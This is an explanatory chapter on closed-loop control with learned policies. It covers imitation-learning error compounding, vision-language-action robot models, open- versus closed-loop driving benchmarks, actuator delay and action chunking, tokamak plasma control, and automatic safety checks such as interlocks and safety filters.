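A learned policy is a neural network that turns readings into an action without comparing plans. In *imitation learning*, engineers train the network to reproduce an expert's actions in recorded demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward. Both suit tasks such as folding cloth, where a good model is hard to write. But the network still produces an action when it is in an unfamiliar state, and that action may look no different from a sound one.

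Imitation can work with little data. ACT, a policy for inexpensive two-armed robots published in 2023, learned delicate tasks from 50 demonstrations each. It did less well in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark with real robots, where it succeeded in 18 per cent of trials under familiar conditions and 8 per cent under unfamiliar ones. These figures come from only five trials per task.

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy after deployment. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes RECAP, a method that researchers applied in late 2025 to robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. It trains the policy on people's demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and interventions by experts when attempts go wrong. One network learns to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and the policy learns which actions did better than predicted. On the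 hardest task, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

### How small mistakes compound

A policy's actions affect which states it meets next. If it makes a mistake, it may reach a state that the expert never visited, where another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the best-known result on this, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to

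ε·T²

If mistakes did not affect later steps, the excess would grow only as ε·T. The square arises because a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, and a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps for it to spoil.

A policy with an error rate of one in a thousand would get 0.1 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task if its mistakes were independent. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average rises to 4.9. For a 200-step task it is 18.8, almost four times as many.

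This is the worst case. Ross and colleagues show that the excess grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the policy has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger, aims for that low error rate. The policy runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the engineers retrain the policy on all the data so far. The expert must be able to say what to do in situations he or she would have avoided.

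Researchers have since disagreed about how serious the problem is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that with a different training loss, imitation has an error bound that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results rely on matching the expert exactly most of the time, which a policy can do when choosing a chess move but not when setting the angle of a valve. They prove that for some physical systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is simple.

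The cooling example shows in simplified form how this can happen. Suppose the expert uses u = x, the load is 0.3, and all the demonstrations come from a settled room, with x = 0.5 and u = 0.5. The rule u = 5·x − 2 fits these data perfectly, but its gain of 5 is the same gain that made the loop unstable when the system had learned a wrong model. The rule would not fit demonstrations from rooms at many temperatures. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise prove that simple imitation works when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out.

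They also find that more complex policies can avoid the problem, including those that use *action chunking*, choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without new readings. Nearly every large robot policy since ACT has used action chunking, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). Robots with these policies therefore run open loop for short periods within a closed loop.

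*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why less feedback can help. If the plant is stable on its own, small errors die out unless the policy reacts to them wrongly, so sufficiently long chunks keep the total error limited however long the task lasts.

Lazzati and colleagues find that this is only part of the explanation. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking. The human demonstrators' actions were also easier to predict from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one, so part of the benefit comes from imitating their delays. The rest seems to come from training one network to act on observations of many different ages, which works like averaging several policies.

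### Vision-language-action models and language-model planners

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network trained first on text and images from the web, then on robot data so that it produces movements as well as words. It usually takes in camera images, an instruction such as "fold the towel", and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a sequence of movements called a chunk. GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, produces 16 actions at a time and runs at 120 actions per second, so each chunk covers about an eighth of a second.

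A *language-model planner* works one level higher, turning a broad request into subtasks expressed in words, which a separate policy carries out. Hi Robot, from 2025, does this for open-ended requests and accepts corrections while the robot works. Some newer models plan and carry out subtasks in one network. π0.5, also from 2025, writes the next subtask before choosing movements and has cleaned homes that were not in its training data. Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between reasoning in words and acting.

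Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) introduced π0.7, a model that also receives pictures of what the scene should look like after the next subtask. A smaller model generates these pictures. Kadam and Parsa report that π0.7 folded laundry using a type of robot it had not been trained on for that task.

Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of π0.5, training data from other robots and places were important for success in new homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

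Most VLAs also choose actions from the current images alone, so a robot may be unable to detect that it has just added salt. Giving the network a long history takes a lot of computation, and the network may learn to rely on cues that correlate with the right action without causing it. MemER, from 2025, instead has a planner select a few important frames to keep, which allows tasks that require several minutes of memory.

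These models can also fail after small changes in the scene. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and LIBERO-Plus repeats its tasks under changed conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one VLA on both, without extra training for the changes:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 96.75% |
| Changed lighting | 94.92% |
| Changed background | 94.05% |
| Reworded instruction | 83.86% |
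| Moved camera | 65.67% |
| Changed starting position of the robot | 60.77% |
| All changed conditions | 80.03% |

A new starting position puts the policy in an unfamiliar state from the first step, much as an early mistake would, but this need not make it fail. A model in *ΔWAM* (2026) that predicts future observations as well as actions succeeded in 96.2 per cent of trials with changed starting positions, but in only 60.9 per cent with a moved camera. The success rate of another model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fell to 9.8 per cent with a moved camera. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) attributes such failures to errors in locating the object.

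Success rates on real robots are also well below the best simulated ones. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average of 81.9 per cent on six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 points better than π0.5. A person putting a book on a shelf doesn't normally fail because the lighting has changed. An operator who checked each proposed movement would notice many of these errors, since a gripper closing beside the object is easy to see.

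### Testing on recordings and testing in the loop

Engineers often test driving software on recordings because this is fast, cheap and repeatable. They compare the path the planner would have chosen with the one a human driver took. The planner's choices don't change what happens next in the recording, so its mistakes can't compound. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and its actions affect the situations it must handle next.

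Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving, to test how well several planners predicted a human driver's path and how well they drove. All scores are out of 100, and the driving scores come from simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car.

| Planner | Type | On recordings | When driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Fixed rule | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | IDM with planning | 42 | 92 |
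| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human driver | Recording | 100 | 80 |

The learned planners predicted the human's path much better than IDM but drove worse. PDM-Open received no information about other vehicles. In one example, it followed the human's lane at first, then repeated its small errors and left the road.

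PDM-Hybrid gives the clearest evidence that the two tests measure different things. Its learned part changes only the points on the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated steering never uses. These changes doubled the score on recordings from 42 to 84 without affecting the simulated driving.

Giving a planner more information can raise its score on recordings but lower its driving score. When Dauner and colleagues gave a simple learned planner the car's motion over the previous two seconds as well as its current motion, its score on recordings rose from 69 to 72 and its driving score fell from 51 to 38.

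*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar rule controls the other cars. That advantage can't explain the whole difference, because IDM still scored 76 and PDM-Open 50 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

Better measures can make tests on recordings more predictive of closed-loop driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from both kinds of test. For seven planners, the distance from the human driver's path did not reliably predict the driving score. For eight planners, a score based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, where 1 would mean the same order in both tests. The sample is small, and the planners also differed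 in their sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that error on recordings predicts driving failures within a single family of models. Recordings may therefore be more useful for tracking one design as it develops than for choosing between designs.

In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, two planners had almost the same overall driving score, but one completed more of its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. This trade-off can't appear when planners are tested on recordings, because the car's progress along the route is already fixed.

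A closed-loop test also has weaknesses. Simulated drivers may not behave like real ones, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the results depend on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a path into steering. As a compromise, *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested car move freely among vehicles that follow real recorded paths, but these vehicles don't react to it.

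A test on recordings is closer to actual use for an advisory tool than for a controller, because a person still chooses the actions and keeps the plant in familiar states. A good record as an adviser is therefore weak evidence that the same software can control the plant alone.

### What a recommender can leave unsaid

A recommender for the cooling example could list the four valve settings with their predicted temperatures and energy use, and leave the operator to choose one. A closed loop has to make that choice itself, so it needs explicit answers to several questions that the operator would settle without writing anything down.

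The most basic choice is how to trade one aim against another. The objective gives u² a weight of 0.5. If the objective covers only the next step, the best action is u = 1 for any weight between 0.45 and 1.85, and u = 2 for any weight between about 0.17 and 0.45. An operator who always picks u = 2 here is acting as if the weight were in the lower range, but probably couldn't tell you that. The designer of a closed loop has to choose a number, and 0.5 is close to 0.45, where the best action changes.

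Some limits on an action may also go unstated. The National Academies give the example of software that recommends daily chemotherapy infusions. The plan might be best for treating the disease but overwhelm the clinic, or the patient might refuse it. A doctor would recognize this and choose another plan. Software that acts automatically would need these limits in advance, and they can change, for instance if home infusions become possible.

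Uncertainty makes limits harder to define. With a limit of 1.3 degrees, the controller chose u = 2 because it predicted 1.1 degrees. But that prediction has a typical error of 0.71 degrees, according to the Kalman filter described earlier. If the errors follow a normal distribution, u = 2 has a 39 per cent chance of breaking the limit, and even u = 3 has a 16 per cent chance. Reducing the chance to 5 per cent would take a setting of about 3.9, which the valve doesn't have. The designer must therefore specify how much risk is acceptable and what the controller should do if no action meets that standard. A recommender can report that no setting is safe enough, and the operator can start switching off equipment.

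A closed loop also needs a rule for when to do nothing. In the one-step calculation, the controller leaves the extra cooling off whenever x is below 0.5, because the improvement would be too small to justify it. Doing nothing can mean leaving the valve where it was, as happens when an operator ignores a recommendation, or closing it, as happens when a controller outputs u = 0. For a moving car, neither keeping the same speed nor stopping is always safe.

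Doing nothing can be better than following an unreliable policy. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several imitation policies on a simulated system that was stable on its own but hard to imitate. Applying no control gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

Learned policies often have no written objective. An imitation policy learns its trade-offs from the people who demonstrated the task, including how carefully they handled objects and when they gave up. Their judgement still shapes the action, but they exercised it in earlier situations, without seeing the present one.

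### When the written objective omits something

Suppose that on humid days, u = 3 makes water condense on the pipes and drip onto the equipment, and the objective does not include this. A controller that looks one step ahead chooses u = 3 only when the room is more than about 3.8 degrees above target, so the omission may go unnoticed for months. On a hot, humid day the room reaches x = 4. The controller minimises the objective, which it calculates as 10.41 for u = 2 and 10.26 for u = 3, so it chooses u = 3.

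On the written objective, u = 2 scores only slightly worse than the setting the controller chose. An operator who had the same figures and remembered the last leak would have chosen u = 2 without hesitation. The controller treats a near-tie the same as a clear win unless the designer programs it to do otherwise.

Even a carefully written objective can imply trade-offs that nobody intended. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop driving benchmark, multiplies a car's score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.7 for running a red light. Wang and colleagues describe a version that also multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Two of these penalties multiply the score by 0.49, which is slightly worse than the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Software that maximised this score would therefore hit a pedestrian to avoid two penalties for driving slowly, though the formula is meant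 for comparing planners and no one would defend this as a rule for driving.

The test on recordings has an omission of the opposite kind, since it does not penalize driving too slowly. Of the eight planners, one called SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and it came third overall on recordings but fifth when driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for excessive caution. This is plausible but not well supported, because the driving scores they used come from a version of the test that, by their own description, counts slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on the recordings than two of the planners that beat it.

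An objective can also specify the wrong quantity, such as a thermometer's reading instead of the temperature. The nitroglycerin worker followed such an instruction, and so does a cooling controller with a biased sensor.

Instructions in ordinary language can still be incomplete. "Clear the table" leaves out what to do with a half-full glass or someone's unfinished letter. A model trained on large amounts of text may fill some of these gaps sensibly, but the person who gave the instruction can't check this in advance. Hi Robot partly addresses this by letting the user correct the robot while it works, but someone has to be watching to object when it reaches for the letter.

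## Acting in time

After the cooling controller chooses u = 2, a message has to reach the valve, the valve has to move and the air has to cool. An operator following a recommendation turns the handle, feels whether it moves and checks the thermometer again later. A closed loop needs hardware and software to do these things, and the action has to take effect before the decision is out of date.

### From command to effect

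The controller usually sends its command over a network to a smaller controller at the valve, which compares the valve's position with the requested one and runs a motor until they match. More cold water then flows, the air cools, and the next temperature reading reflects part of that cooling.

Engineers can check the action at several points along this path. A reply from the local controller confirms only that the message arrived. A position sensor can show that the valve moved, a flow meter can show that water is passing through it, and the thermometer can show that the room is cooling. If a pump has failed, the reply and the valve position both look normal.

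Equipment can also receive a command and fail to carry it out. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a fusion experiment. If the controller requested too little voltage when reversing the current in a magnet coil, the power supply could get stuck and deliver no current for some time. The team penalised currents near zero during training, and the controller learned to request more voltage when reversing a current.

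Networks can also lose messages, so engineers have to decide what the valve does when no command arrives. Suppose u = x, the load is 0.5 and the room has settled at 0.83 degrees above target. If one message is lost and the valve keeps its last setting, the temperature stays the same. If the valve closes, the next reading is 1.25 degrees above target. But with a gain of 3 and no load, keeping the last setting can be worse. A room 1 degree too hot gets u = 3 and is 0.6 degrees too cold five minutes later. If the next message is lost, keeping that setting cools the room to 2.0 degrees below target, while closing the valve would leave it 0.5 below.

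If a reply is lost, the controller may send its command again. This is harmless if the command is "set the valve to 2", but "open the valve by 1" would take effect twice. The direct digital controllers of the 1960s calculated changes like the second.

### Saturation and rate limits

Every actuator has a limited range and *saturates* when a command exceeds it. If the cooling valve can't exceed u = 3, it can remove a heat load of up to 1.5. With a load of 1.7, the room settles at least 2 degrees above target, however high the gain.

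Saturation also causes trouble for a controller with an integral term. Suppose u is the latest error plus a fifth of the sum of all errors so far, which is another way of writing the direct digital formula given earlier. The room starts on target with a load of 0.3. The load then rises to 1.7 for an hour and falls back. The valve is fully open for most of that hour, but the sum keeps growing, so the valve stays fully open after the load has fallen. Engineers call this *windup*, and it makes the room 2.8 degrees too cold. If the controller instead adds each change to the valve's actual setting, the room gets only 0.4 degrees too cold.

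A *rate limit* restricts how fast an actuator can move. For example, a controller with a gain of 1.8, which removes a small deviation in a single step, might have to cool a room that is 4 degrees too hot, with no load. If the valve can move anywhere between 0 and 3 at once, the room reaches its target in 15 minutes without overshooting. If the valve can move by only 1 unit per step, it is still mostly open when the room reaches the target, and the temperature falls to 1.3 degrees below target. The rate limit has no effect on a deviation of 0.5 degrees, so a test with small deviations would not reveal the overshoot.

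### Actions that cannot be undone

Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effect. If the valve opens too far, closing it will let the room warm up again, but water that has dripped onto the equipment may already have caused damage. Feedback can correct an error only if a later action can undo it. An irreversible action is effectively open loop, because the measurement of its result arrives too late to correct it.

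Designers can delay such an action as long as possible, check its preconditions just before it, or divide it into smaller steps. A robot lighting a candle can adjust its grip on the match several times before striking it. A person's approval is most useful just before the strike, because the robot can still correct any mistakes it made earlier.

### How delay limits the gain

Delay makes a controller respond to a situation that has already changed. With no load and no added delay, the rule u = k·x gives

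x[t+1] = (0.9 − 0.5k)·x[t]

Deviations shrink if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which gives the critical gain of 3.8 mentioned earlier. If each command takes effect one step (five minutes) late, the equation becomes

x[t+1] = 0.9·x[t] − 0.5k·x[t−1]

To find out whether deviations shrink, suppose that each step multiplies them by some number z. Substituting x[t] = zᵗ gives

z² − 0.9z + 0.5k = 0

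For gains above about 0.4, the two solutions are a complex conjugate pair, so the temperature oscillates. Their product is 0.5k, so each has magnitude √(0.5k). The oscillation dies out only if 0.5k is less than 1, which requires a gain below 2.0. With a delay of two steps, the equation is a cubic and the limit falls to about 1.29.

Engineers keep well below these limits. The table shows the effect of using half the maximum gain when the load is 0.5.

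| Added delay | Largest stable gain | Half that gain | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 5 minutes | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 10 minutes | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.18 |

An operator who takes ten minutes to approve each command reduces the loop's usable gain by about two thirds. Keeping the old gain is dangerous because the temperature swings grow. With a gain of 1.8 and a ten-minute delay, a room that starts 1 degree too hot is 1.6 degrees too cold after 25 minutes and 2.3 degrees too hot after 50.

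The controller can recover some of the lost gain by responding to the temperature it predicts for the moment its next command will take effect. It bases this prediction on its model and the commands still awaiting approval. This technique is called a *Smith predictor*. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that engineers at EAST, a Chinese fusion device, have used it to control faster instabilities. But the prediction depends on the model being accurate, and it can't account for a disturbance that begins during the delay.

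In return for the lower gain, the operator has ten minutes to catch a mistake. On the humid day described earlier, that would have been long enough to reject u = 3 and avoid a leak. Waiting does little harm in this room, because from 2 degrees above target, with a load of 0.3 and no extra cooling, the temperature rises by only 0.19 degrees in ten minutes.

Even so, approving every command may not be worthwhile. With a command every five minutes, one bad command in 100,000 means about one leak a year. If a leak costs $50,000 and operators would prevent half of them, approval saves about $26,000 a year, much less than it would cost to employ people to review commands day and night. It would be cheaper to ask for approval only when the controller chooses u = 3.

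### Nested loops

Most machines combine slow and fast control in *nested loops*. A slow planner sets a goal, a middle layer turns it into motions or setpoints, and a fast controller keeps the machine to them. The Port Arthur refinery used a simple version in which a computer adjusted the setpoints of conventional controllers.

Each inner loop should be several times faster than the one around it. If the cooling valve's local controller positions the valve within seconds, the five-minute temperature loop can be designed as if the valve moved instantly. If positioning the valve took five minutes, it would add a step of delay and reduce the temperature loop's largest stable gain from 3.8 to 2.0.

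*WB-WAM* (2026) describes a humanoid robot with three control layers that run at different speeds. A large model receives a camera image, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and predicts 32 actions. The robot carries out the first 20 at 20 actions per second, so the model uses a new image about once a second. A smaller policy runs 50 times a second and keeps the body following the plan. Another loop sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. The robot can therefore respond to a push almost at once, but it may take a second or more to react if someone moves a cup it is reaching for.

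In other designs, the layers run at more similar speeds. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), for example, a planner running about 10 times a second guides an action policy running about 20 times a second. *HODAgent* (2026) puts a check between its planner and its motion-planning layer. The check compares each requested action with what that robot can do and applies the robot's limits. The planner requests movements with a definite end, such as walking a given distance, then uses the result to decide whether to continue, stop or replan.

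A system's reaction time can't be worked out from its update rate alone. The robot in *Acting While Understanding* (2026) exchanges data with a separate server that runs its model. This exchange typically takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, which the model's reported speeds do not include. A loop that runs 50 times a second may also be using an image that is several steps old.

### Action chunking

Large robot models often take longer to compute an action than the robot takes to carry it out. Action chunking gets around this by predicting several actions at once. π0.5, the household robot model described earlier, predicts 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, or one second of movement. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out 25 of them, then stops until the next chunk is ready.

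In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) measured a computing time of 76 milliseconds for this model, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. The robot stands still while it waits for each chunk, which takes up about 15 per cent of the time. An event just after the robot takes an image can't affect its movements for almost 0.7 seconds, because the robot must first finish computing the current chunk, carry out 25 actions from it and compute the next one. Shorter chunks would let it react sooner but make it stop more often.

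The robot could keep moving if it computed the next chunk while carrying out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the next one takes it under. Switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them could send it into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues propose *real-time chunking*, a method that makes the new chunk continue the old one, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. In one of their examples, a chunk has 16 actions, and the robot carries out four actions from the old chunk while the new one is being computed. The method therefore fixes the first four actions of the new chunk at their old values. It allows the next seven to change but draws them towards the old plan, less strongly the further ahead they are. The last five have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the model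 generates them freely.

The method needs no retraining, but it works only with models that generate a chunk by gradually refining random noise. The delay must also be no more than half a chunk, because the robot needs enough old actions to carry out while it waits.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots in six tasks, including folding shirts, making a bed and lighting a candle with a match. They made 480 attempts over 28 hours, adding a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds to some attempts to represent a larger model or a distant server. They measured the share of the task completed per unit of time.

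Real-time chunking performed best at every delay, though its lead was statistically significant only with extra delay. Its performance did not fall as the delay increased, while the stop-and-wait method became steadily slower. With the extra delay, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

The method was faster even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes. It had a large advantage in lighting the candle, the only task the robot couldn't retry. The researchers ran only ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay, and they work for Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5.

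Real-time chunking hides the delay but doesn't remove it. It takes longer to calculate than ordinary chunking, so the delay is about six steps even without the extra 100 or 200 milliseconds. If the robot starts calculating a new chunk as soon as the last one is ready, an event can take up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, to affect its movements. This matters little when the robot is handling a shirt on a table, but more when a glass is falling. Black and colleagues also tested simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, where the method again handled delay better than the alternatives, but they didn't test walking robots in the real world.

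### Later work on chunking

In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) later removed the method's extra calculations during use by training a model to continue from actions that were already fixed. This reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. In simulation, the new version did better at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter ones. On real robots that made espresso and built cardboard boxes, the two versions performed about equally well, although Black, Ren and colleagues claim an improvement in their introduction. The new version must also be trained for the range of delays it will meet.

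The slowdown from the original method depends on the equipment. Black, Galliker and Levine's figures imply that it slows π0.5 by a factor of about 1.3, while *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured a factor of 1.79.

Another problem is that the robot and its surroundings change while the model is computing. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that neither version of real-time chunking explicitly corrects for the robot's own movement during this time. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a module that predicts what the robot will observe when the new actions begin, an approach similar in principle to the Smith predictor. *React When You Need To* (2026) has the model start a new calculation in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule.

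### Magnetic control of a plasma

Some tasks happen too fast for a person to help. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better, but if it moves slightly up or down, the displacement grows exponentially until a controller corrects it or the plasma hits the wall.

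Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a neural network to control the plasma in TCV, a Swiss tokamak. In their most stretched plasma, displacements grew exponentially at a rate of about 1,400 per second, fast enough for 1 millimetre to become 10 centimetres in 3.3 milliseconds. In a simple one-variable model, a controller that responds in proportion to the displacement can stabilise the plasma only if the total delay is less than 1/1,400 of a second, or about 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes around 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, so an operator following advice on a screen would act far too late, even if the advice were perfect.

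The network read about 90 sensors and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second. Only half of each 100-microsecond cycle was available for its calculations, so the researchers kept the network small. They trained it in a simulator that included delays and measurement noise, then used it on the real device without further adjustment. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network at a set time. In a test that changed the plasma's current, shape and position, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current (about 0.5 per cent of the target) and 0.75 centimetres in the shape.

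*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar method to a tokamak in San Diego. The tokamak's conventional system has a loop that controls the plasma's shape 4,000 times a second and a faster one that controls its vertical position 20,000 times a second. A neural network replaced the shape loop and issued a command every 250 microseconds. In one experiment, the researchers also switched off the fast vertical loop, and the network kept control until the end. But heating the plasma more than in the network's reference case pushed the plasma's outer edge much closer to the wall. A second group of controllers, trained with a different treatment of temperature and pressure, handled such changes better.

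Xing and colleagues tested a learned controller for the plasma's vertical position on EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN. The plasma was lost in 38 per cent of 251 earlier experiments on this device, and vertical movement accounted for 77 per cent of the identified causes. The learned controller kept the plasma stable in more than ten experiments, but only for short periods, such as a fifth of a second. In seven of these, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the conventional controller's, and it used less voltage. This is too little evidence to show that it would prevent plasma losses.

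Conventional controllers already work at these speeds, so fast control doesn't require machine learning. Degrave and colleagues claim that the main advantage of their network is that researchers can specify a new plasma shape without designing new controllers. The network left small constant errors in some quantities, as the rule u = x does. Xing and colleagues added an integral term to their controller to reduce such errors. In simulation, this cut a measure of accumulated error by 78 per cent but required about a quarter more voltage.

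People still decide what the plasma should do, but they do so between experiments. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that helps with this planning. A designer specifies the desired current, density and shape, and the controller tries to produce them in a simulation of EAST. It stays within the limits on the current in each coil and on how fast that current can change. Coil currents change within milliseconds, but the density takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve, so the controller has to handle both speeds. In 1,024 simulated plans, it formed the required type of plasma in 86 per cent and held it to the end in 58 per cent. Most failures were at high currents, which helps the designer see which plans are unlikely to work. The controller runs a closed loop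 inside the simulation, but the designer uses it as decision support.

### How much time a person has

A person can approve an action only if they have time to notice the situation, understand it and reply, and the actuator has time to respond, before the delay does damage. If the server room's extra cooling fails at a load of 0.5, the temperature takes about 35 minutes to rise from 0.83 to 3 degrees above target. That's enough time for an operator to consider a proposal, but there is much less time when a walking robot loses its balance.

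The number of actions also matters. The Google data centre described earlier had more than 100 fans and valves, and its controller could change them every 30 seconds. An operator could review any one of these changes but not all of them.

| What a person can do | Time available | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Minutes or more, with few actions | Changing a server room's setpoint once an hour; choosing the targets for the next plasma |
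| Set limits and stop the system | Seconds to minutes, or too many actions to review | Folding laundry with a robot; adjusting 100 fans and valves every 30 seconds |
| Set goals and limits only beforehand | A fraction of a second | Keeping a humanoid robot balanced; holding a stretched plasma in place |

One machine can involve all three. A person might approve a humanoid robot's task, limit its speed and stop it if it picks up the wrong object, but can't advise it on keeping its balance.

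Designers can sometimes give people more time by making the physical system slower or more stable. A robot arm on a table can hold its position while someone checks its next move, and a robot with a wide, wheeled base can hold still more easily than one on two legs. When Degrave and colleagues had their network control only the plasma's position and current, the plasma it produced was less stretched and did not have the vertical instability. But researchers stretch the plasma because it then keeps its heat better, so gaining time this way would reduce performance.

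## Automatic checks in place of a human veto

An operator who approves each recommendation is also a safety check, because he or she can refuse a bad one. When actions are too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve, designers combine several automatic checks. These require different amounts of information about the plant. A limit on the valve's range needs no model, while a safety filter needs one to predict the next temperature.

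Suppose the equipment in the cooling example is at risk if the room gets more than 4 degrees above target, so the limit is x = 4. The valve can take any setting from 0 to 3. The load is d = 1.2, the room has reached x = 3, and a controller that gives too much weight to saving energy proposes u = 0.2. At that setting, the room would be 3.8 degrees above target after five minutes and 4.5 after ten, and eventually settle at 11.

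### Hard limits and interlocks

A *hard limit* is a fixed bound that applies whatever the controller requests. A limit on the valve's setting is easy to enforce but doesn't help here, because 0.2 is well within the valve's range.

An *interlock* blocks an action or shuts equipment down unless a condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open. In the server room, a thermal switch could cut the power to the equipment at x = 4. The switch needs no model and works even if the controller has crashed. But it acts only at the last moment, and it stops the work the cooling supports.

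An interlock is most useful if it shares nothing with the controller. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires nuclear plants to separate their safety systems completely from their control systems. Separation also keeps the safety system simple enough to examine thoroughly.

Limiting each action may not limit the combined effect of many actions. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software described earlier, limited each movement of the stabiliser but could repeat the movement many times.

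### Rejecting uncertain actions

A controller can also reject actions whose results it can't predict well enough. At x = 3, with the typical prediction error of 0.71 degrees used earlier, u must be at least 2.1 to keep the chance of passing 4 degrees below 5 per cent. In a hotter room, the controller might have to reject every setting and use a fallback.

This check is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate, which for a neural network may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. It can also stop a system from learning, because a controller that takes only actions with low estimated uncertainty never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty about others.

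### Safety filters

A *safety filter* examines each proposed action just before it reaches the actuator and changes it if necessary. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters either replace a risky action with one from a fallback policy or adjust it until it meets a safety condition.

Suppose the condition is that each step must keep at least half the present distance from the limit. At x = 3 the distance is 1, so the next x may be at most 3.5. This requires

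3.9 − 0.5·u ≤ 3.5

so u must be at least 0.8. The filter raises the proposed 0.2 to 0.8, but it would pass a proposal of 1.5 unchanged. For any temperature and load, the rule is

u ≥ 0.8·x + 2·d − 4

If the controller keeps proposing 0.2, the filter sets u to 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.4. The temperature rises to 3.5, then 3.75, then 3.875, approaching 4 without reaching it. Engineers call a quantity used this way a *control barrier function*. In this example, it is the distance 4 − x.

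A simpler filter would require only that the next x be no more than 4. It would allow u = 0.2, and the room would reach 3.8. If the valve can move by only 1 unit per step, u can then rise only to 1.2, and the room reaches 4.02, just over the limit. Keeping half the distance makes the filter act earlier, while the valve still has time to open. A stricter rule that kept 90 per cent of the distance would require u = 1.6 at the first step, leaving the controller less freedom to save energy.

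The filter depends on a correct state estimate. If the thermometer reads 1 degree low and the controller keeps proposing too little cooling, the room settles at 4.8 degrees while the display shows 3.8. Random errors matter too. With the typical error of 0.71 degrees, u = 0.8 leaves a 24 per cent chance that the room will rise above 4 degrees at the next step.

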